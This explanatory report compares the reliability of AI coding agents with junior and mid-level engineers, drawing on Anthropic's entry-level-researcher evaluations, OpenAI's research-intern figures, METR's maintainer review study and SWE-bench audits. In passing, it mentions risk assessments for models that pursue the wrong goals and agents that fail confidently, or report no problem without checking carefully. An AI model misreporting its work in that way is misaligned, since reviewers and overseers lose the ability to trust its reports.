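# How reliable AI-generated work is compared with a junior engineer's, and how much checking it needs

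## What is being compared, and the terms for judging it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, editing files and running programs, rather than only answering a question. *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey report from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, found that 37% of respondents used agents at work every day in April 2026, up from 14% in the site's 2025 survey. A common piece of advice is to treat the agent like a junior engineer, whose work is useful but needs checking. This advice assumes that agents and junior engineers make mistakes about equally often, and that the same checks will find them. Testing that assumption requires knowing how software teams accept work from anyone, and defining reliability more exactly than people do in everyday use.

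### One task for two workers

Suppose an online shop has a program that charges customers' cards by sending a request to a payment company and waiting for an answer. Sometimes no answer arrives within the time limit (a timeout), and the sale fails. The team asks a junior engineer, and separately an AI agent, to make the program try again when a request times out.

*Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, which Leach wrote for the payment company Stripe, lists three possible causes of a missing answer: the connection may never have opened, the payment company's computer may have failed halfway through, or the charge may have succeeded and only the confirmation was lost. The obvious solution is to send the request again, which takes a few lines of code, but in the third case this charges the customer twice. The assignment doesn't cover that possibility.

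Payment companies offer a remedy called an "idempotency key", a unique identifier that the shop's program generates for each purchase and sends with every payment attempt. If the payment company has already handled a request with that key, it returns the stored result without charging again. Adyen's *API idempotency* (2026), another payment company's documentation, says that a shop can resend a payment after a timeout and the customer will still pay only once.

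Adding a key does not always prevent duplicate payment attempts, though. *Idempotency Issue Causing Duplicate Payment Attempts Through the Square Payments API Integration*, a post on the payment company Square's developer site, describes duplicate attempts that occurred even though the developer had added keys. They happened mostly on slow connections and too rarely to reproduce at will. Generating a new key for each attempt can cause this, because the payment company then treats each attempt as a separate purchase. A reviewer who checks only that a key is present would miss the error.

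### How a change travels from assignment to use

Whoever takes an assignment writes and tries out the change in a separate copy of the team's shared code. Willison (2025), in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, argues that whoever wrote the change should prove it works in two ways before asking colleagues for their time. They should see the code do the right thing themselves, and they should supply an automated test, a small program that runs the new code and fails if someone later removes the change. Agents can do much of this too, since they run the code they write.

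The author then opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code that others can accept or reject. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes it as gathering the altered lines, the discussion and the results of automated checks in one place. For the payment task, a typical automated test would imitate a payment company that never answers and confirm that the program sends the payment request again. Both the safe and the dangerous versions pass that test. To tell them apart, someone has to think of writing a test that records the charge first and then drops the confirmation.

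Next, someone other than the author reviews the change. According to its published account, Google requires review for nearly every change and splits it into three approvals. A colleague confirms that the code does what the author says and that others can understand it. An owner of that part of the code decides whether the change belongs there. The third approval covers the style and good practice of the programming language. One person can give all three, so a senior engineer who owns the code needs only one colleague's approval, while an intern submitting the same change needs an owner to approve it. Google also ranks correctness below comprehensibility among the benefits of review and leaves many correctness checks to automatic tools, so a reviewer's approval is weaker evidence of correct code than an outsider might expect.

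After a pull request is approved, someone merges it, which adds the change to the shared code. In many projects, a maintainer, who is responsible for the project's code, decides whether to merge. GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request* also describes a setting that merges a change automatically once it meets the project's requirements. If the new code causes problems once it is in use, the team can revert it, meaning withdraw the change after the merge. Reverting a change that charges customers twice prevents further double charges, but it doesn't refund the customers already affected.

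The main formal check on a junior's work is therefore the review before the merge. Some checking also happens earlier and leaves no record, such as when a junior halfway through the work asks a colleague what the program should do if the first charge did go through. Verification means any check of whether work is right, such as review, tests, running the program or repeating the analysis.

### Junior, mid-level and agent

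A junior engineer is in roughly the first two years of paid work, receives defined tasks, and normally has their output reviewed by colleagues. Companies' job descriptions are more consistent about the defined tasks than about the years. At Redgate, a maker of database software, engineers at this level deliver smaller, well-defined pieces of work, and the company expects them to make mistakes and learn from them. Under Dropbox's *IC1 Software Engineer*, an entry-level engineer works with specific guidance from a manager or technical lead and goes to the manager when stuck. Their code should be free of glaring errors, with any bugs "in edge cases or design, not mainline paths".

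In the payment task, a lost confirmation is an edge case. A junior engineer can miss it and still be doing the job as Dropbox defines it, so we can't assume that the human in the comparison gets this right.

A mid-level engineer completes defined tasks without close supervision but does not set the direction of a system. GitLab's *Development Department Career Framework* expects "Intermediate" engineers to plan, estimate and deliver small and moderate solutions independently, given clear requirements, but also says they need supervision to deliver projects on time. Redgate's *Software Engineer (Mid-Level)* asks for a few years' experience and a solid grasp of fundamentals. Dropbox's *IC2 Quality Engineer*, one level up on a neighbouring career track, describes an engineer who independently works out the right solution to a defined problem. The line between junior and mid-level is blurry,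 but spotting the hidden risk of a double charge in the payment task falls close to it. A manager would be more disappointed to find that mistake in a mid-level engineer's work than in a junior's.

The agent is harder to define than either person. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) treats a coding agent as a language model plus a harness, the surrounding program that gives the model information and tools and determines whether it keeps working. Changing the harness can change how well the same model performs. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 284 tasks in answering questions about code, writing tests and reorganising programs. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 43.5% of attempts in its maker's own harness and 38.0% in a minimal one. A result for "AI" therefore applies only to the model, harness and kind of task tested.

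### Four meanings of "reliable"

In ordinary use, a reliable worker is one who is usually right. This can be measured by the error rate, which is the share of pieces of work that contain a serious mistake. The detection rate is the share of existing mistakes that a check finds, and the remaining error rate is the share of pieces of work that still contain a serious mistake afterwards. If 20 of 100 changes contain a serious mistake, and review finds the mistake in 15 of them, the error rate is 20% and the detection rate is 75%. If those 15 are fixed, the remaining error rate is 5%.

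Two workers with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they repeat a success. Suppose one worker succeeds at a particular task 90% of the time, with each attempt independent of the others. The chance of succeeding in all of five attempts is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Suppose another worker has ten kinds of task, and always succeeds at nine of them and always fails at the tenth. This worker also averages 90% across the ten, but always repeats a success, and a manager who knows about the tenth kind can give it to someone else.

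Researchers measure an agent's consistency by giving it the same task several times and counting only the tasks on which it succeeds every time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) traces the practice to τ-bench, a 2024 set of simulated customer-service tasks, and reports that GPT-4o, an older model, succeeded in 61% of single attempts on the shop tasks but succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25% of them. In the tests by Raghavendra and colleagues, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 43.5% of attempts but succeeded in all three attempts on only 29.2% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard for the agent and the attempts were independent, it would have succeeded all three times on only about 8% of tasks. If it had always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest, the figure would have stayed at 43.5%. The measured value lies between the two, so the agent could do some tasks dependably, while on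 others the outcome changed from one attempt to the next. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, has a similar result on one group of 48 tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% of them and all three times on 31%, so success depended on the attempt for about eleven tasks.

Repeated attempts matter even though a team merges its payment change only once, because teams judge workers by past results. An agent that handled timeouts safely last month may write the dangerous version today from the same instructions. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of harness and model 52 times each on a single task, improving a program that predicts late flights, and found that identical runs of one pairing varied more than the pairings differed from one another. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time.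 Comparing one trial of an agent with one trial of a junior would probably be even less reliable. Nobody can run the same experiment on the junior, who remembers the first attempt.

A worker's results can be repeatable and still wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score consistency by taking an agent's success rate *p* on each task, computing (2*p* − 1)², and averaging over the tasks. A task with a 90% success rate scores 0.64, one with a 50% rate scores zero, and one on which the agent always fails scores a perfect 1. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes coding agents that fail confidently, consistently and with no outward sign. If an agent leaves out the idempotency key in all five attempts, comparing the attempts will not reveal the omission.

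It is therefore valuable for a worker to be honest about failure. An agent is honest in this sense if its report matches the result, whether or not it intends to be truthful. Rabanser and colleagues divide this property into calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence agrees with the success rate, so that jobs marked 80% certain turn out right 80% of the time. Discrimination means that confidence is higher on the successes than on the failures. An agent that marks every job 90% certain and is right on 90% of them has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so a reviewer with ten such jobs can't tell which one to read closely. A note on the payment change saying that nobody had tested a lost confirmation would be far more useful.

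The remaining meaning of reliability is that errors do little harm. Code that fails to retry leaves the shop where it was, while code that retries without a proper key takes customers' money and does much more harm, though each counts as one error. Rabanser and colleagues account for severity by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breach. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

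Their scheme also includes robustness, which this report groups with repeatability. A robust agent does just as well when its tools return errors or when someone words the same instruction differently. They tested 15 models, running each task five times. Most models coped well with faulty tools, but many did worse when instructions were reworded. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. How much reliability a team needs depends on who checks the output. In their judgement, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable where nobody reviews its work.

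### Why a fair comparison is hard

People tend to give AI the tasks that suit it, which distorts comparisons with human work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem when measuring how much AI speeds up programmers. It paid 57 developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR concluded that its figures probably understate the benefit of AI. In everyday work, the same habit makes agents look better than they are, because the tasks that suit them less go to people. Job descriptions show that managers also select tasks for juniors. Comparing tasks of equal length, measured by the time a skilled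 person would need, removes part of the distortion, but those tasks can still differ in how well they suit an agent.

Most studies also lack a comparison group of junior engineers. METR's participants had a median of ten years' experience. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites a comparison by the review-software company CodeRabbit of 320 pull requests with an AI co-author and 150 that people wrote alone, but doesn't give those people's seniority. Agents that do worse than such a mixed group might still match its juniors, while agents that do better have probably exceeded what the advice about junior colleagues requires. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't adds another bias, because Osmani reports that stronger developers are more likely to use it.

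Finally, the junior is now likely to be using AI too. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of almost 900 people, designed with OpenAI, which found that 68% of early-career developers used AI at work every day, against 56% of experienced ones. Willison complains of juniors who hand colleagues enormous AI-written changes without testing them. A reviewer who receives the payment change from a junior may therefore be reading an agent's code. If the junior is listed as its author, any double charge it causes will be recorded as a human mistake. Studies from before these tools spread avoid that confusion, but the juniors in them worked differently from most of those a team would hire today.

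## How AI compares with junior and mid-level staff on assigned tasks

Researchers have rarely tested AI directly against a particular grade of staff. The closest attempts come from the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, which have each asked whether their models can do the work of a beginner in their own research departments. Both companies looked at work their employees do, which makes the results more useful than most test scores. But neither company had a group of beginners do the same tasks, so its view of how well beginners would do them is mostly opinion.

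### Anthropic's entry-level researcher

Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger precautions as its models become more capable. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes how the model was tested before release, lists the relevant levels of ability. One is the ability to "fully automate" the job of an entry-level, remote-only member of Anthropic's research staff. If a model reaches that level, Anthropic has to identify the most immediate risks from models that pursue the wrong goals and explain how it has reduced those risks to an acceptable level. The company therefore had a practical reason to decide whether its AI was as good as a beginner, and some reason to prefer the answer "not yet". It was unsure enough about Opus 4.6 that it wrote a report on those risks anyway.

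This test is harder than the usual advice about junior colleagues implies. "Fully automate" covers the whole job, including vague assignments that take a week and decisions about what matters to the company. A model could do every well-defined task as well as the beginner and still fail the test. Anthropic's beginners are also researchers at a leading AI company, so they are probably stronger than the average junior engineer. A model that falls short of them may still match an average junior engineer on ordinary tasks.

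Anthropic began with automated tests, including several in which the model had to improve machine-learning code. For most of them, the company estimated how long a skilled person would need to reach a given result.

| Task | Opus 4.6's result | Result to beat | Human effort that represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a low-level calculation run faster | 427 times faster (190 times in the standard harness) | 300 times | about 40 hours |
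| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34 times faster | 4 times | 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot's controller | score of 22 | 12 | 4 hours |
| Forecasting from past data, medium version | error of 5.76 | 5.8 (lower is better) | 8 hours |
| Forecasting from past data, hard version | error of 5.86 | 5.3 (lower is better) | no estimate |
| Writing a compiler, which translates code for a computer, for an unfamiliar language | passed 66% of complex tests | 90% | 40 hours |

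The first row may overstate the model's lead over a beginner, because Anthropic ran each test 30 times and in most cases reported the best attempt. An agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 (1 − 0.9³⁰), but a manager who assigns a task once gets an ordinary attempt. Unlike most assignments in a software team, most of these tasks also have a numerical target, such as speed, so the model can keep adjusting its code until the number improves.

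Opus 4.6 looked weaker on a more conventional test. Anthropic gave it 45 real bug reports that would each need more than an hour of engineering work. Over ten attempts, the model fixed an average of 21.24 of them, or 47%, just below the company's 50% threshold.

Another set of tests used scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. The company reasoned that a model unable to do most of them would not meet its expectations of an entry-level researcher. It set the threshold at 0.6, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124. Passing did not show that the model had reached entry level, although failing would have been strong evidence that it had not. Because the tests could no longer determine whether the model was at that level, Anthropic asked its staff.

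### The survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic asked sixteen members of its technical staff whether three months of improvements to the harness and tools would have a more than 50% chance of making Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the model's heaviest users, but this one deliberately included people from general research channels and maintenance roles.

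Eleven of the sixteen thought a replacement unlikely, three thought it likely with the improvements, and two thought it was already possible. Several of those last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with that view, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and said that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 of 16.

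METR (2026) reviewed the risk report in which Anthropic relied on this survey and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse question and Anthropic's framing of it, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that the risk report relies substantially on evidence the public can't see and only summarizes the survey's results.

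Sixteen people is a small sample. If Anthropic had picked them at random, zero yes answers would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with up to 17% of all its technical staff saying yes. The original five yes answers would be compatible with about 11% to 59% saying yes. The staff's estimates of how much more productive Opus 4.6 made them also varied widely, from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

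The follow-up was also lopsided, because asking only the people who said yes to reconsider can lower the count but can't raise it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suspected that the conversations in effect reminded people how important it was not to say yes. He also thought the 50% cut-off was too high for a safety rule. In his view, even a 10% chance that the model could replace a researcher should trigger the precautions, but the survey counted someone who put the chance at 10% as a no. This second objection matters less to a manager, who wants to know what a worker will probably do and can correct a wrong guess later.

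In their comments, several staff thought the model had enough "raw power" for entry-level work, and with some help it had sometimes finished in less than a day a task that would take a beginner a week. But it missed consequences of its changes that the tests didn't cover, had trouble revising a plan when new information arrived, and lost track of context in large codebases. It was also poor at finding simple solutions. It persistently struggled to manage itself through a week of ambiguous work and to understand the organisation's priorities well enough to make trade-offs.

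Anthropic's records of how engineers used Opus 4.6 also contained a significant number of real tasks that the model had failed and that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This is the closest the assessment comes to a direct comparison, but Anthropic did not count the tasks on which the model succeeded and a junior researcher would have failed. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher in February 2026. It doesn't show that a junior researcher would have made fewer mistakes on a typical defined task.

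Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an estimate of how much of the company's AI research its models carry out. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated that work on a scale from no AI involvement to AI working entirely alone.

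None of the measured work reached the top of the scale. In August, about 26% was one level below, where AI does most of a task from a broad instruction and a person only supervises. That share was under 1% in February, when Anthropic surveyed its staff about Opus 4.6. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that Anthropic weighted tasks by the human working time they take, so a large number of trivial tasks could not have produced the rise.

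Doing most of a task from a broad instruction is roughly how a junior engineer works on a good day and how a mid-level engineer works routinely. The index records who does the work but not how well they do it. A team might let an agent lead because it is fast and cheap, even if a junior would get the job right more often. Another concern is that Claude rated Claude. An error in those ratings could affect the 26%, though it would have to be large and growing to explain most of the increase since February.

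According to The Rundown AI, METR has estimated that Anthropic's models have been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. Those gains may not carry over to work with less clear goals, where Anthropic's staff had found Opus 4.6 weakest.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined pieces of research while people direct it, even when the work would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

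Companies also give junior engineers defined tasks under direction, so OpenAI's claim is closer to the everyday comparison than Anthropic's test is. But OpenAI's definition says "can" without setting a success rate, so a system that completed a three-day task on one attempt in five would arguably meet it, while a human intern with that record would not keep getting three-day tasks.

According to the same report, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on which agents succeeded over the preceding six months. Tasks of a few days are several times longer, and OpenAI acknowledges that more complex tasks need more steering. The intern claim is therefore plausible if a supervisor follows the work closely, but much less plausible if the supervisor checks only the finished work.

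OpenAI published newer figures in November, in a second report under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). These count only the tasks that agents completed without anyone intervening. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. Between March and October, unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of task mattered even more than its length. From the start of August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (watching for problems while a new model learns), but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

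A 46% success rate on half-day tasks is poor for a mid-level engineer, who should need little supervision. These tasks are short, and a manager would soon raise concerns about an engineer who needed help with every second one. Monitoring is the exception, since a 79% success rate might be tolerable there if the failures were easy to notice.

The comparison with a junior is much less clear. A junior who gets stuck and goes to the manager, as Dropbox expects, has not failed at the task, but OpenAI's measure does not count an agent's task as an unaided success if a person had to step in. A fair comparison would need the share of half-day tasks that juniors finish without any correction. That share is probably well below 100%, especially for people new to a large system, but OpenAI's figures don't include it. They also don't distinguish an agent that stopped to ask a sensible question, which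 a supervisor would much prefer, from one that went wrong until somebody noticed.

### How OpenAI judged success

OpenAI had many tasks to assess, so it used what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that examines other agents' work and labels the outcome. For the September analysis, the company grouped tasks by how long a person would need to do them and calculated the success rate using only tasks with a definite result.

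Leaving out the undecided tasks can change the success rate a lot. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, and the classifier labels 32 as successes and 38 as failures but can't classify the other 30. The reported success rate is 32 out of 70, or 46%. The true rate would be 32% if all the undecided tasks had failed and 62% if all had succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but the undecided tasks are not a random selection. For example, a researcher who glances at a disappointing result and abandons it may leave little evidence of the failure. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures don't form a single series.

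The classifier can also be wrong about the cases it does decide. If it made the same proportion of errors on every kind of task, those errors would bring high and low success rates closer together, and the real gap between monitoring and serving code would be wider than reported. But the errors may well differ between tasks. A training run is probably healthy most of the time, and when it is, an agent that reports no problem is right whether or not it looked carefully. Broken serving code tends to be noticed sooner. Some of the agents' apparent skill at monitoring could come from the typical case being easy.

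Researchers may also have changed what they delegate, as OpenAI itself warned. Suppose agents succeed on 70% of easy two-to-four-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones. If a fifth of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 22%. If researchers learn which tasks suit the agents, and the easy share rises to three-fifths, the success rate rises to 46%. That is almost exactly the increase OpenAI reported, even though the agents in this example have not improved.

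The bias could also run the other way. In September, OpenAI found that researchers were handing over more high-level work and longer tasks as the year went on. Sorting tasks by length removes part of that effect, but if the tasks within each group also got harder, the figures understate the improvement. Choice of task is unlikely to explain the whole doubling, given how much models improved on other tests over the same months. But nobody can tell from these numbers how much of it came from the agents and how much from the people using them.

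This matters less to a manager than to someone forecasting AI progress, because managers also choose suitable tasks for juniors and need to know how often delegated work comes back finished. But the 46% figure is for OpenAI's own researchers, who use agents all day and have had months to learn what to give them. A team that is new to agents and hands them assignments in the order they arrive should expect worse results from the same model.

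### Whether one grade can describe an agent

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gave Devin an employee-style performance review in 2025. It rated the agent senior at understanding code but junior at carrying out work. Devin did well when people gave it clear requirements at the start, and worse when they changed them partway through. Cognition sells Devin, so its praise deserves some scepticism, but it has little reason to invent weaknesses. Anthropic's staff later described the same trouble with changing plans in their own model, Opus 4.6.

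OpenAI's experience also supports the comparison with more senior staff. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI does not believe the questions moved to another channel staffed by people. Colleagues who know the system well normally answer such questions, rather than interns. The decline doesn't prove that the agents' answers were good, but researchers would presumably have gone back to their colleagues if their experiments still weren't working.

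Some AI contributions are above the level of most engineers. The Rundown AI reports that in interviews, OpenAI researchers credited the company's Codex agent with helping to generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They also criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless AI output produced in bulk.

The junior half of the verdict still holds after several generations of models. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the October announcement of a new coding test, attributes the need for human intervention to three weaknesses: models struggle to infer what the user wants, respect unstated constraints, and anticipate the long-term consequences of a change. The payment task from the previous section involves all three. An agent that can explain idempotency keys very well may still write code that charges the customer twice, because the assignment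 mentioned only timeouts.

People have uneven abilities too, but a job grade works reasonably well for them because their skills tend to develop together. Someone who can explain how a large system fits together has usually spent years working on it, breaking things, dealing with the complaints and learning to ask what an assignment left out. A manager who hears a good explanation can therefore guess that the person is also careful. The same guess is unsafe with an agent, which acquires its knowledge of code differently. A reviewer impressed by an agent's explanation of the system may check the accompanying change less carefully, which is probably the most serious mistake that the comparison with human staff encourages.

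Using an average grade doesn't solve the problem, because it hides which kind of task needs more help. Suppose a team gives an agent 100 monitoring tasks and 100 tasks writing serving code, and OpenAI's success rates apply. The agent finishes 104 of the 200 unaided, or 52%. It needs help with 21 of the monitoring tasks and 75 of the coding tasks, but a supervisor who plans around the average will expect to help with 48 of each.

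An agent's apparent level also depends on the test. On the previous version of Cognition's benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder 1.0 scored fairly close together, at 54.6% and 47.0%. On the new version, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria, they scored 45.5% and 24.3%. These are weighted scores, with zero for any solution that fails an essential requirement, so they don't measure the share of tasks done correctly or how often maintainers would accept the work. The benchmark has no human participants, so it doesn't establish what a junior or mid-level engineer would score.

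It makes more sense to grade an agent separately for each kind of work. An agent may be as useful as an experienced colleague for explaining unfamiliar code or finding out why an experiment has stalled, based on evidence from OpenAI and Cognition. On a contained task with clear requirements, it is at least comparable to a junior and much faster. When the requirements are incomplete or likely to change, a competent junior may still be the safer choice because they are more likely to notice that something is missing and ask. None of these sources measures this last difference directly, and the best models of late 2026 may have narrowed it.

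In one survey, OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the most capable agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The choice was hypothetical, and nobody had to say which colleagues would go. The answer reflects the agents' total value to the team, which includes making the remaining 60% more productive, so it doesn't show that agents could do the work of the missing 40%.

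### Other professions

Outside software, studies usually compare AI with experienced professionals. OpenAI's GDPval, a set of work tasks introduced in 2025, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, financial analysts and mechanical engineers. Professionals averaging 14 years' experience supplied the human work, and expert graders compared it with the AI's without knowing which was which. In the first results, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 71% for its GPT-5.2 model.

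An AI that matches someone with 14 years' experience on a GDPval task has very likely matched a junior too, while one that loses may still have done so. Even at 71%, graders preferred the professional's work in more than a quarter of comparisons, and the score doesn't show whether the AI's version was slightly less polished or contained a mistake that would have cost a client money. The tasks also come with their instructions and materials already assembled, which removes much of the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic's staff.

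The comparison in biology is also with experts. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 scored 48% on multiple-choice virology questions that include images, while human experts averaged 22%. It scored 60% on a set of unusual questions about biological engineering. People with doctorates in biology scored 14%, although they answered only some of the questions. A junior laboratory scientist would presumably have done no better than they did.

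More than a dozen experts, including virologists and immunologists, tried the model on longer problems and found it valuable for summarising research and producing many ideas quickly. They also encountered overconfidence, invented citations and poor judgement about which ideas were worth pursuing. A laboratory head would see the last two as faults to train out of a new assistant, but would not expect them from one who could outscore senior staff in an examination.

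## How often reviewers would accept the work

Most AI coding benchmarks use automated tests instead of expert graders like those OpenAI used for GDPval, and they mark a task as solved if the agent's code passes every test. A maintainer may still reject code that works because it is hard to read, repeats something the project already has, or alters files unnecessarily. These faults do no immediate harm, but they make later changes slower and riskier. The maintainer may also spot a bug that no test covers, such as the double charge in the payment task.

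*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example of working code that is still unacceptable. A program printed warnings from many places, and the task was to write one function for printing warnings and use it everywhere. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is the same either way, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest to the screen. Under the grading criteria, this is a reason to refuse the merge. A junior engineer could easily make the same mistake, and a reviewer would send the code back with a one-sentence comment.

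### METR's study with four maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often open-source maintainers would accept AI work that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 projects. Each task consists of a real bug report or request, the change a person wrote to resolve it, and tests for that change. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects, who covered 95 of the tasks.

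The AI work came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. These models were released between mid-2024 and September 2025, so all are well behind the best models of December 2026.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI pull requests on GitHub and either accepted each one or requested changes. When they requested changes, they gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change, though they could sometimes have guessed from the style. Some of the arrangements favoured the agents. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, and it deleted leftover debugging files. The maintainers also had to work without their projects' usual automated checks, because those checks no longer ran on the old version of the code.

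Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, to see how often this panel would accept them. The maintainers accepted only 32 (68%). On average, they rated the human changes about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejected changes were probably close.

METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by a baseline of 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's work, the agent's adjusted score is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human changes pass the tests.

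On average, the agents' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below their test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These two gaps determine the averages themselves. If *g* is the test score and *m* the unadjusted acceptance rate, then *g* − *m* = 34.9 and *g* − *m*/0.68 = 24.2, which gives *g* ≈ 58 and *m* ≈ 23. So out of 100 tasks, the agents passed the tests on about 58, and the maintainers would have merged about 23 of those solutions, or 33 after the adjustment. With the adjustment, maintainers would turn down about 24 of the 58 solutions that passed, or 42%, which METR describes as roughly half. Without it, they would turn down 61%.

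The baseline is the weakest part of this calculation because it depends on 47 changes. The 95% confidence interval around 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's published margins of error exclude this uncertainty. If the true baseline were 54%, maintainers would reject about 27% of the test-passing work. If it were 80%, they would reject about 51%. Some maintainers may also have recognised human changes that their own project had merged and gone easier on them, which would make the baseline too high and the agents look worse than they were.

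METR grouped the reasons for rejection into poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to solve the problem properly. As the models improved, more of their work failed on code quality alone. Reviewers accepted hardly any more of Claude Opus 4's work than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but much of the work that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and was rejected only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

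To check whether the maintainers were rejecting work merely over style, METR also used a more lenient standard. A change counted as good enough if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The agents' scores were still only about half their test scores. These were also small jobs, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average.

The gap looks even larger when measured by task length. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would pass the tests half the time on 50-minute tasks, but would satisfy a maintainer half the time only on tasks of about 8 minutes. These estimates are rough because the benchmark contains few long tasks.

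METR warns against reading the results as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent submitted one attempt and couldn't revise it after feedback, as human developers usually do. METR thinks better instructions could probably remove many of the quality problems. This caveat is the most important detail of the study for a comparison with junior engineers, because the maintainers were comparing an agent's first draft with a person's finished work. A junior's first drafts may well need changes more often than not, too. The study gives a good reason not to merge an agent's change just because the tests pass, but it doesn't show that a junior would have done better.

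### Faults in the benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified also has flaws. OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark in 2024, has stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults.

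Most often, the tests were too strict. One set required a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In other cases, the tests covered more than the description did. One task described a single bug, but its tests checked the fixes for three. A junior engineer given either task would also have failed.

Other faults raise scores. The tasks come from public code, which AI companies use to train their models, and every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original solutions or task descriptions. Given a short piece of one description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact human fix. It also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, apparently with help from its training data.

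The 59.4% amounts to 82 faulty tasks, so an agent that failed only those would score about 84%. The best published result at the time of the audit was 80.9%. When scores are that close to the ceiling, a lead of two or three points may come from memorization or lucky guesses.

These faults do little to weaken METR's main finding. Tests that are too strict cause good work to fail, but the finding is about work that passed. METR assumed that maintainers would reject everything that failed the tests, and tried to check this by showing them a few of the failures. The maintainers found acceptable work on only 1 of 27 tasks, though METR had not chosen those tasks at random. Memorised solutions would probably have helped the agents by making their changes more like the ones the projects had already merged.

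OpenAI recommended that other companies switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, as reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and engineers in a separate review judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

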